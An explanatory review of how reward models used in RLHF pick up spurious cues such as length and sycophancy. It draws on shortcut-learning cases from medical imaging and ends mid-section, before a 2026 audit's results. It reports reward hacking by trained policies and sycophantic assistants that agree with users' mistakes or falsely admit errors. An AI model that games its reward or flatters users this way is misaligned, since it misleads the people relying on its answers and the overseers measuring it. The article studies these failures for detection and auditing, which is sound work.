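# Finding spurious cues in reward models before policies exploit them: methods and lessons from medical AI

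## Reward models, spurious cues and the comparison with medicine

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to a response written by an AI system. Developers use these scores to train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this family of methods, people compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a language model, called the policy, then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

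A reward model's score is an imperfect proxy for a quality that nobody can write down as a formula, such as helpfulness. The model may reward a spurious cue, which is a feature, such as length or a confident tone, that raises the score but has no bearing on that quality. A policy trained against the reward model learns to produce the cue. This is one form of reward hacking, in which a policy gets a high score without the quality that the score should measure.

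A related problem appeared earlier in medical imaging, where classifiers that seemed to recognise disease were relying on traces of where and how a hospital had taken the image. Researchers in that field have tested three ways of finding such cues: saliency methods, counterfactual data and stratified evaluation. In principle, an auditor can also apply all three to a reward model before any policy is trained against its score.

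### Learning a score from comparisons

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three basic steps in RLHF. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

The preferences are usually comparisons, in which an annotator sees a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained this way, annotators ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of the response into a single number.

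People disagree with one another and with themselves, so the reward model has to predict probabilities. The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses. The formula fits an annotator who perceives each score with random noise added and picks the response that then looks better. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that the sigmoid corresponds to noise with a Gumbel distribution.

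Suppose that A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that an annotator will choose A about 73 percent of the time. A difference of 3 would give about 95 percent, and equal scores would give 50 percent. Adding 10 to both scores would not change the prediction, so a score of 2 has no meaning on its own.

Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. In this example, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. A choice of B also leads to a larger training step, which raises B's score relative to A's.

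This loss depends only on how well the scores predict the recorded choices, not on the quality of the responses, so any feature that helps with the prediction will lower it. If annotators chose the longer response in 65 percent of pairs, a reward model that ignored content could give every longer response an advantage of 0.62 points, which corresponds to a predicted probability of 65 percent. Its average loss would fall from 0.693, the value for random guessing, to 0.647. This gain is small, but it is available from the first training step.

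### From scores to behaviour

Once the reward model is fixed, developers train the policy to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is a prompt, y is a response sampled from the policy π, and π_ref is a reference policy, usually the same language model before this stage of training. The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty: the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy, and β sets the price of moving. Best-of-N selection is a simpler alternative that leaves the language model unchanged: it samples N responses to a prompt, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score.

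The objective has an exact solution, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) use as the starting point of their analysis in *Reward Bias Substitution*. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by e^(r/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Small errors in the score can therefore have large effects. If the reference policy produces two responses equally often, but one scores a point higher because of a spurious cue, the optimal policy produces that response about 7 times as often as the other when β is 0.5, and about 22,000 times as often when β is 0.1. Actual training runs move towards this optimum but stop short of it.

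The solution also shows that the size of the scores matters at this stage. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of responses identically and still produce different policies.

Developers now have alternatives to a single learned score. Many use generative judges, language models that read a prompt and two responses, write a short explanation and then give a verdict. These judges are cheaper than human annotators, but Lambert finds that they tend to score lower than dedicated reward models on benchmarks built for reward models. Another alternative is the rubric, a list of criteria written for one prompt. A language model marks the response against the list, and the marks become the reward. One of Lambert's examples is a ten-item rubric for a prompt requesting five obscure artifacts to put in a museum exhibit. Five of the criteria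 are hard rules, such as naming exactly five artifacts, and the other five are looser principles, such as using engaging language.

These alternatives make the grounds of a judgement easier to inspect but do not remove the problem. A criterion such as "engaging language" still leaves room for surface features to affect the score. The standard judge instructions in MT-Bench, a benchmark for chat models, include an order to ignore response length, so its designers evidently expected length to influence the judge. Lamparth and colleagues define their framework for any numerical reward, including rewards from generative judges and rubrics.

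### What makes a cue spurious

In statistics, a correlation is spurious when neither variable causes the other. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, say this can happen by chance or because a third variable drives both. In their example, the moon's phase governs both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night, so the two are correlated, although altering the tide would not brighten the sky.

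A confound is a factor in the data that is linked to both an input feature and the label, and so makes a spurious cue predictive. Preference data have many possible confounds. Suppose half the responses in a dataset come from a stronger language model that also writes longer responses. Annotators prefer its responses because they are more accurate. Length then predicts the label, and the confound is which model wrote the response.

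Shortcut learning happens when a model learns to rely on spurious cues because they predict the label in the training data. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) demonstrate this in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* by training a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the stars and moons to other corners, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned to classify the pictures by position instead of shape.

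At least three rules would have solved the original task: one based on shape, one based on position and one based on counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing a model on data from the same source as its training data would not show which rule it had learned. The same problem arises when developers check a reward model on held-out comparisons from the same annotators and language models as its training data. Accuracy on those comparisons measures how well the reward model predicts the annotators' choices, regardless of which cues it uses.

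Calling the position rule a shortcut assumes that someone wanted the network to use shape. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". Bell and Wang found that machine-learning researchers seldom apply the statistical definition of a spurious correlation. In a first sample of 65 papers, very few relied on a formal causal account. In the rest, researchers called a correlation spurious for more practical reasons, which Bell and Wang sort into four types: it is irrelevant to the task, it fails to hold on new data, a human would not use it, or it does harm.

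For reward models these reasons can conflict. If annotators really do like long answers, a reward model that favours length meets the standard of human-likeness. But if the task was to pick out correct answers, favouring length may be a serious mistake by the standard of relevance.

Response length is hard to classify as an informative or spurious cue because it can be partly both. Lambert prints two answers to a question about sleeping better. The short one recommends a regular bedtime, no late caffeine and a quiet, dark bedroom. The long one adds morning light, advice for people who lie awake and a note on when to see a clinician, along with headings, lists and a summarising rule. An annotator may prefer the long answer for its extra advice or because it looks thorough, but the recorded label is the same either way.

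One solution is to specify which effect of length is unwanted. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) did this in *One Bias After Another*, using grade-school mathematics problems. For each problem they generated a correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer (184 words) and a more verbose version of the correct answer (477 words). They required only that length not affect the reward when correctness stays the same, so that a reward model picks the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is short or long. This rules out rewarding length and also penalizing it, as some newer reward models do. The requirement is still a choice, since a developer who values brevity could reasonably want the verbose version to score lower.

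Lamparth and colleagues formally define a feature as spurious if the expected true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and all the other listed features are held fixed. The definition is relative to an audit distribution, the prompts and responses used to examine the reward model. Length generally does not count as spurious, because a longer answer can be better by covering more. But length is also tied to hedging and to sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and a reward model may be reacting to those. The authors accept that their definition errs on the side of calling such mixed features relevant.

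Preference data alone cannot show whether a cue is spurious, because many reward functions fit the same set of comparisons. Lamparth and colleagues point out that a larger sample does not remove this ambiguity. Whether a cue is spurious therefore depends on what the score is for, and an auditor has to decide that before measuring anything.

### Why medical classifiers are a useful comparison

A model trained on medical labels can learn to rely on the circumstances in which they were collected. Geirhos and colleagues recount a well-known case in which a classifier detected pneumonia well in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from hospitals it had not seen. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the image, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. For preference labels, the circumstances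 include who the annotators were, which language models wrote the responses, and how the screen presented the choice.

Medical classifiers also had the high test scores that make a shortcut easy to miss, and other researchers have since had years to re-examine them. The pneumonia study dates from 2018. Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026) are still working on the same weakness in chest X-ray classifiers in *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*, and they cite later work showing that COVID-19 classifiers also exploited confounds. Researchers have had much less time to examine reward models for language, since Lambert dates the establishment of an academic literature on them to 2024.

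The comparison with medicine is imperfect in two ways. Batchuluun and colleagues could use an outline of the lungs to separate relevant from irrelevant parts of each X-ray, but a written answer has no such outline, and one sentence can carry both the content and the confident tone. The second difference matters more for what an audit before training can guarantee. During training, a policy searches for whatever the reward model scores highly, whereas patients do not try to score well on a diagnostic model.

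### Three methods, three questions

Saliency methods try to show which parts of an input a model's output depended on by giving each pixel or word a score for its contribution. In medical imaging, the result is usually a heatmap laid over the scan. Batchuluun and colleagues warn that a model can remain biased even when its heatmap looks reasonable.

To measure the effect of a single feature, an auditor can prepare a counterfactual pair, two inputs meant to differ only in that feature, and compare their scores. The short and long versions of a correct mathematics answer are such a pair, provided the rewriting changed nothing else important.

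Stratified evaluation shows where a model fails by measuring its performance separately in subgroups, such as cases with and without a suspected cue. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of spurious correlations in machine learning, defines groups by combining each label with each spurious attribute. For a reward model, this could mean separating the comparisons in which the better response is longer from those in which it is shorter.

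## Case reports of medical classifiers that relied on confounds

Much of the evidence that medical classifiers learn spurious cues comes from case reports, in which researchers studied one model or a small family of models and tried to work out which cues it used. Most of these reports measure performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). This is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. AUC resembles a reward model's accuracy on preference pairs, which is the share of pairs in which the model scores the preferred response higher.

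### Traces of the hospital and the scanner

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, built a pneumonia classifier that recognised hospitals by a metal token. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the Indiana University Network for Patient Care. They trained networks on the NIH and Mount Sinai images and kept the Indiana images for external validation, which means testing a model on data from a source not used in training.

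Pneumonia labels were far more common at Mount Sinai (34.2 percent of images) than at NIH (1.2 percent) or in Indiana (1.0 percent). Zech and colleagues attribute the gap partly to Mount Sinai's patients and partly to its labeling software. Most Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The software also labeled radiology reports more liberally, counting a report as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

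A network trained on both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. It also did worse on each hospital alone, with 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. A network that detected only signs of disease would be unlikely to do so much better on the pooled images than on either hospital's. One that also recognised the hospital could raise its pooled score by ranking most Mount Sinai patients above most NIH patients, because Mount Sinai supplied 91 percent of the pneumonia cases in the pooled data and only 20 percent of the other images. The researchers also tested a model that ignored the image and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, and it reached an AUC of 0.861.

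A separate network correctly identified the source hospital for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. Heatmaps highlighted the metal tokens that technicians place in a corner of the image to mark left or right, but masking the tokens would not have hidden the source. The researchers divided each of 100 NIH images into a grid of 49 regions, and on average about 36 of the regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 percent certainty.

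None of this proves that the pneumonia network used the information. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues built five datasets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5 percent and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new images from both hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
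|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the gap between the hospitals widened, internal performance rose and performance in Indiana fell. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that dataset had only 39 pneumonia cases, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the lowest figure runs from 0.552 to 0.730. Still, this is the best evidence in the study, because the researchers changed the strength of the confound and kept the rest of the design constant.

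The network was a research model for a simulated screening task. Networks trained at a single hospital did significantly worse on images from the other training hospital, but they did about as well on images from Indiana as on new images from their own hospital.

Using images from only one hospital would not have removed the problem. Another network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient images from its emergency department images without error, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1 percent against 32.8 percent). The researchers learned how the network told them apart only when they looked through the images by hand. The two departments had scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images in inverted colours, with air in white.

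A year later, several of the same researchers studied hip fractures in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019). They used 23,602 X-rays from the Mount Sinai system, 3 percent of which were labeled as showing a fracture. From these images, they tried to predict fractures and 19 other variables: five patient traits, such as age and a recent fall, and 14 details of how the hospital had handled the case. Every prediction beat chance. The models identified the scanner perfectly (AUC 1.00), and they predicted whether a doctor had ordered the scan as a priority (AUC 0.79) about as well as they predicted a fracture (AUC 0.78).

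Most of these variables were statistically associated with fracture, so the fracture model could have been using any of them. Badgeley and colleagues tested this by matching, a way of building a test set in which the suspected confounds no longer predict the label. For each fracture image, they picked a fracture-free image with patient and hospital records as similar as possible. The AUC was 0.77 with randomly chosen comparison images and 0.76 after matching on age and sex. Also matching on body mass index, pain and recent falls lowered it to 0.67. Adding the hospital variables lowered it to 0.52, no better than guessing, so an audit that controlled only for age and sex would have missed the problem.

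The collapse was so complete partly because of how the researchers built the model. To train many models quickly, they took image features from a network pretrained on everyday photographs and compressed them to the ten numbers that captured the most variation. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of those ten, so the fracture model had little other information to use. It also had only 572 fracture images to learn from. The study shows that a respectable AUC can come almost entirely from confounds, but it is weaker evidence about classifiers built with more care.

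The same matching left the AUC of a hip fracture model by Gale and colleagues unchanged at 0.99. That model used X-rays cropped to the hip joint and kept at a much higher resolution. It was also trained on about twice as many examples, with a higher share of fractures. But its patient records contained fewer variables to match on, which made the test easier.

Badgeley and colleagues considered what would happen if a radiologist relied on a model like theirs, which they did not build for clinical use. A model working alone can benefit from detecting signs of a recent fall, but a radiologist who already knew about the fall from the patient's record would unknowingly count it again when using the model's score.

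### Traces of a clinician's judgement

Some cues, such as surgical ink beside a mole, enter the data because a clinician has already suspected or treated the disease. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler and colleagues (2019) tested a melanoma classifier that was already approved as a medical device in Europe and had been trained on more than 120,000 images.

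The researchers photographed 130 lesions with and without gentian violet ink on the skin, then cropped the images to leave the ink out. Of the 107 benign moles, the classifier wrongly flagged 17 without ink, 58 with ink and 3 after cropping. Its specificity, the share of benign moles it correctly cleared, fell from 84.1 percent to 45.8 percent with ink and rose to 97.2 percent after cropping. The photographs with and without ink are counterfactual pairs that the researchers made by hand, so there is little doubt that the ink caused the fall. It is less clear why specificity was higher after cropping than in the original images without ink. Other features around the moles may have misled the classifier, or the closer view may have helped.

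The ink's effect was hard to see in sensitivity and AUC. The classifier caught 22 of the 23 melanomas without ink and all 23 with it, so a test on melanomas alone would have made the ink look harmless or even useful. The AUC fell only from 0.969 to 0.922 because it compared inked moles with inked melanomas, and the ink raised the scores of both. The harm was clear at the fixed threshold for calling a lesion suspicious, which more moles crossed when inked. An audit of a reward model can miss a cue in the same way if both responses in every test pair contain it.

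Heatmaps also linked the blue markings to the false alarms. Winkler and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have learned this cue because markings were common in the melanoma images used for training. Zech and colleagues note that chest drains can mislead a classifier in a similar way, because they are used to treat collapsed lungs and so appear in many images labeled with that condition.

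Treatment can also change the outcome that a model learns to predict. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted to hospital and the rest treated as outpatients. The data were tables of medical history, symptoms and test results. One system learned explicit rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

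Asthmatic patients with pneumonia really did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to admit could have led doctors to send asthmatic patients home, even though their survival depended on hospital care.

Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The team assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, although nobody could see it by inspecting them. The team judged the networks too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression, whose asthma weight anyone could see and correct.

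Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, with a more accurate model that people could still read. It has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where E[y] is the predicted probability of death and g converts it to a scale on which contributions add up. Each fⱼ is a curve that shows how one feature, such as age, changes the predicted risk, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features. The asthma term again lowered the risk. So did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspect that earlier or more aggressive care explains those as well. An expert can set a suspicious term to zero or redraw its curve. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly above the 0.846 of a random forest, a standard method that is much harder to read.

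Inspecting the model revealed the asthma rule, which external validation might have missed. If other hospitals also send asthmatic patients to intensive care, the rule would predict deaths well there too. But this method needs inputs that already have names, such as asthma or age. A reward model's input is free text, so an auditor would first have to decide which features to name.

### COVID-19 classifiers

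In the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups published classifiers that seemed to detect the disease in chest X-rays with very high accuracy. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) is one of the fullest investigations of what such classifiers had learned.

Images of COVID-19 were scarce, and developers often took all of them from one source and all their other images from another. The researchers call this worst-case confounding. A classifier can then get every training example right by recognising the source. The usual corrections for confounding do not help, because source and diagnosis are perfectly correlated in the data. A preference dataset would have the same flaw if one language model had written every preferred response and another had written every rejected one.

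DeGrave and colleagues trained several networks on a dataset that reproduced this approach, then tested them on held-out images from that dataset and on a second dataset that stood in for new hospitals. Performance stayed high on the held-out images but fell by half on the second dataset, according to the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington computer science school where the team worked. The researchers then trained networks on the second dataset, expecting less confounding because its images all came from one region, but these networks showed a similar drop on outside data.

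A drop in performance on outside data shows that a classifier has a problem but doesn't identify the cause. To find the cues, the team used saliency maps, which often highlighted the left and right markers, the corners of the image and the diaphragm. The maps highlighted these areas along with the lungs in some images and instead of the lungs in others. Janizek stressed that the classifiers could appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that the problems became clear only across many images.

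The team also used generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images, to make counterfactual versions of the X-rays. These can reveal cues that a heatmap cannot. A heatmap can highlight a marker in a corner, but Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* that the overall brightness of an image is hard to assign to particular pixels. Even when a heatmap highlights the right object, it does not show which property of the object matters.

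DeGrave thought that such classifiers were rarely or never used clinically, since doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. The Allen School account mentions one possible exception, a model called COVID-Net. Several hospitals had apparently installed it, but it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, found a similar gap after taking more care to remove obvious cues. Some earlier developers had compared adults with COVID-19 to children aged one to five with pneumonia, so a classifier could separate the groups by lung size alone. Ben Ahmed and colleagues avoided this dataset, used images as close to raw as they could get, and cropped them to the lungs to remove dates, letters and arrows.

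Their first network learned from German COVID-19 images and NIH pneumonia images. Its AUC was 1.00 on held-out images from those sources and 0.38 on images from other sources. An AUC that far below 0.5 suggests that the cues it relied on were associated with the opposite diagnosis in the new images. The researchers trained a second network on both kinds of image from one regional health system in Spain, where a single team had prepared them all. Its AUC was 0.96 on held-out images and 0.63 on images from elsewhere. Removing the most obvious difference between the sources reduced the problem, but much of it remained.

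Ben Ahmed and colleagues also warn that some cues may carry over to new hospitals. They suggest that shared confounds could explain why the network trained on Spanish images correctly classified 88 percent of a US dataset not used in training, compared with 68 percent for the network trained on German images. This is weak evidence, because every patient in the US dataset had COVID-19, so a network could do well by labelling most images positive. But Zech and colleagues had raised the same concern about portable scanners. Doctors tend to use them on sicker patients, so a classifier that recognised portable scans could pass external validation and still add little to what the doctors already knew.

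Cropping and masking cannot remove a cue that runs through the whole image. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, studied two such cues, contrast and sharpness. Both vary with the scanner, its settings and the manufacturer's processing software, and both affect the lungs as much as the background. A single X-ray contains no marker or other object that would alert a person to them.

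Zhang and colleagues' "shortcut detective" is a network that checks a dataset for shortcuts before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. To build it, they took 46,894 chest X-rays with no abnormal findings, randomly split them into two groups, and altered the contrast or sharpness of one group. They then trained the network to tell the groups apart. Neither group showed signs of disease, so the network could learn to detect only the alteration.

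The researchers tested each detective on a COVID-19 dataset from Henry Ford Health, where positive and negative images came from the same hospitals over the same months. Each detective had to do no better than chance on the original images, and the AUCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.56. It also had to separate the classes almost perfectly on copies with the cue added to one class, and every detective did.

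The team then applied the detectives, which had no training on COVID-19, to four other COVID-19 datasets. On COVIDx, a public dataset from the group behind COVID-Net, the detectives separated positive from negative images with an AUC of 0.84 by sharpness and 0.81 by contrast. On the other three datasets, which medical professionals had assembled, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56.

Zhang and colleagues also trained two ordinary COVID-19 classifiers, and choosing between them by internal test scores would have selected the one that did worse on three cleaner datasets. The classifier trained on COVIDx scored 1.00 on COVIDx test images but between 0.57 and 0.61 on the cleaner datasets. The one trained on Henry Ford images scored 0.78 on its own test images and between 0.75 and 0.79 on the cleaner datasets.

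This comparison does not isolate contrast and sharpness, because COVIDx may contain other cues. A detective can also find only the cue it was designed to find. The idea is still easy to apply to preference data, where a developer could check how well length or formatting alone predicts annotators' choices before training a reward model.

### Models that read images and text

Newer medical systems often combine an image encoder with a language model to answer questions about a scan. They can pick up cues from the wording of a question as well as from the image. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) argues that accuracy on the standard benchmarks overstates visual reasoning, because models can rely on shortcuts in the text.

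*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) measured how much such models' answers depended on the image. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model earns reward for answers that match a known solution, raised accuracy but made the models depend less on the image. This resembles reward hacking, although the reward came from checking answers rather than from a learned reward model.

Images in these benchmarks contain cues too. *MedQA-MM* (2026) lists many of them, including arrows that point to the abnormality, hand-drawn circles, tubes and catheters, brand names on devices, and text that identifies a portable scan. It recommends removing arrows unless reading marked regions is part of the task. For circles and boxes, it recommends removing the mark and retesting the model, and dropping the question if the edit makes the image hard to interpret. Signs of disease can also serve as cues.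 Many chest X-ray classifiers learn to detect several conditions at once, and *RoentMod* (2025) argues that they may use one condition as a stand-in for another that often occurs with it.

Janizek and colleagues describe a case in which the cue was still unknown. Earlier researchers had asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant. It did about equally well on lighter and darker skin, but when they added worked examples to the prompt, it improved on darker skin and got worse on lighter skin. Janizek and colleagues' method requires access to a model's activations and gradients, so they could not apply it to GPT-4o. They looked for an open model with the same behaviour and found OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct.

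Their tests of the method also show how an auditor can blame the wrong feature. Suppose a classifier judges pneumonia by cloudy areas in the lungs and ignores the left-right marker. If an auditor tests it on images from a hospital where one style of marker usually appears with pneumonia, the marker will correlate with the classifier's predictions, and the auditor may conclude that the classifier relies on the marker.

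To measure this risk, the researchers trained 60 copies of a multimodal model on simple pictures in which a feature such as colour made one answer less likely. They reversed this relationship in the pictures used for the audit. Their method found the true direction of the feature's effect in 92 percent of cases, compared with 18 percent for a simpler method that only correlated features with the model's outputs. An auditor of a reward model faces the same risk when, for example, the longer responses in the test set are also the better ones.

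### How common such failures are, and how many go unnoticed

These cases can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because researchers tend to investigate models they already suspect. DeGrave and colleagues, for example, doubted the published COVID-19 results before they began. Some investigations found no problem, including those of the Gale model and three of Zhang's four datasets, but these weren't chosen at random either. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) names shortcut learning as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable imaging models, but this is a judgement about causes and the paper gives no count to support it. In orthopaedics, the review *Who Is the Surgeon Now* (2026) still presents the 2019 hip fracture study as the canonical example.

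Researchers continue to report similar cues in other fields. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) describes this bias in an imaging technique that combines light and sound. *Assessing genotype–phenotype correlations in colorectal cancer with deep learning* (2025) reports that faint pen marks on slides occasionally drew the model's attention, although the researchers expected at most a minor bias. Some teams now plan for confounds from the start. The protocol for a prostate biopsy system, *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment* (2025), identifies the slide scanners as an important confound and sets out steps to limit their effect.

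The number of missed cues is even harder to estimate. Badgeley and colleagues could match patients only on variables the hospital had recorded, and Zhang and colleagues looked for two cues they had chosen in advance. Zech and colleagues concede that they could not fully assess what else had contributed to the differences between hospitals. External validation can reveal a problem without a list of candidate cues, but only if the cue stops predicting the label at the new site.

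The team behind the 1990s pneumonia project knew several ways to repair the asthma error in the neural networks, such as retraining them without asthmatic patients. It still kept the networks out of the clinic because it could not tell what other dangerous patterns they had learned. In a hypothetical example from Caruana and colleagues, pregnant women also receive unusually aggressive treatment for pneumonia, so a network could learn that pregnancy lowers the risk of death and advise against admitting them.

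## Spurious cues observed in reward models and in the systems trained on them

The two best-documented cues in reward models are length and sycophancy. Researchers first noticed both in trained policies and later traced them to the reward model. The purpose of an audit before training is to find such cues in the reward model before a policy learns to exploit them.

### Length

From 2020 onwards, several teams that used RLHF reported that responses grew longer during training. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) notes that these teams largely dismissed the growth as a side effect of proximal policy optimization (PPO), their reinforcement learning algorithm. Singhal and colleagues looked for the cause in three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to questions, Stack contains technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD contains synthetic conversations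 in which a language model wrote the better and worse responses under different instructions.

On WebGPT, the average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or word fragments) during training. The researchers sorted responses into bands of 20 tokens and compared rewards before and after training within each band. Improvement within bands accounted for 2 percent of the total gain in reward, compared with 27 percent on RLCD and 53 percent on Stack. The WebGPT figure is rough because few responses from the trained policy were as short as the original ones. In a second WebGPT run, a stronger KL penalty kept the lengths before and after training closer together, and improvement within bands accounted for 15 percent of the gain.

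The team then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, simulated annotators built on OpenAI models preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 56 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for the policy trained on the real reward model. On RLCD, the rates were 64 percent for the length-only policy and 63 percent for the policy trained on the real reward model.

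Simulated annotators may favour length, but that does not fully explain the result. On WebGPT, sampling eight responses from the starting model and keeping the longest gave longer answers than the length formula did, but they won only 48 percent of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to reach the target length with more descriptive answers.

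Changes to the reinforcement learning stage, such as a stronger KL penalty or a deduction for long responses, often reduced the growth in response length but never eliminated it, which suggested that the reward models were contributing to it. Within sets of eight responses to the same prompt, the correlation between reward score and length averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.67 on RLCD and 0.55 on Stack.

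These correlations are surprisingly strong given that annotators only slightly favoured longer responses. The longer response won 55.7 percent of comparisons in WebGPT, 59.6 percent in Stack and 63.1 percent in RLCD. To explain the difference, the researchers tracked how confidently the reward model predicted each training label. Its predictions stayed close to even on most pairs. The longer response had usually won in the pairs it predicted confidently and correctly, and the shorter one in those it predicted confidently but wrongly. A small set of easy pairs that fitted the length rule may therefore have shaped the model more than their number would suggest.

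In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) found the same bias by examining the reward model directly. They trained one on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of judgements about helpful and harmless responses, and used it to score 4,000 responses from a model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Longer responses tended to score higher. A developer could run this check before training any policy, although the correlation alone does not show whether the higher scores reflect padding or useful extra content.

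### Sycophancy

Sycophancy also appeared in finished assistants. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave more positive feedback on a poem or an argument when the user claimed to like it. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 percent of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27 percent.

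The researchers then looked for the cause in HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features predicted 71.3 percent of annotators' choices on held-out pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model (Anthropic's term for a reward model). Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. Its effect was modest, since no single feature changed a response's probability of winning by more than about 6 percent. Annotators also favoured truthful responses.

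Sharma and colleagues next examined the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They wrote prompts around 266 misconceptions and compared sycophantic replies with corrections. The sycophantic reply scored higher than a plain correction 95 percent of the time. This comparison favored the sycophantic replies, because each was the highest-scoring of 4,096 samples under a related preference model, while the plain corrections gave no explanation. Corrections that explained the user's error usually scored higher than the sycophantic replies, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply scored higher 45 percent of the time.

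The effects on policies were mixed. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the policy increasingly tailored its feedback to users' tastes and repeated their mistakes more often. When the researchers instead used the same preference model for best-of-N selection on an older model, that model repeated users' mistakes less often. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training stages probably contributed, and an audit of the preference model could have explained only part of the assistant's behaviour.

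### Five reward models tested in 2026

Fein and colleagues examined whether these cues persist in five open reward models. The oldest, from 2023, is based on the language model DeBERTa. The other four, one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI) and three from the Skywork family, are more recent and near the top of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models.

The length test used the mathematics problems described earlier, each with an incorrect solution, a concise correct one and a verbose correct one. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, generated the solutions by attempting each problem 100 times and then expanding a correct solution into the verbose version. The researchers measured how often each reward model scored the concise correct solution above the incorrect one, and how often it scored the verbose correct solution above the incorrect one.

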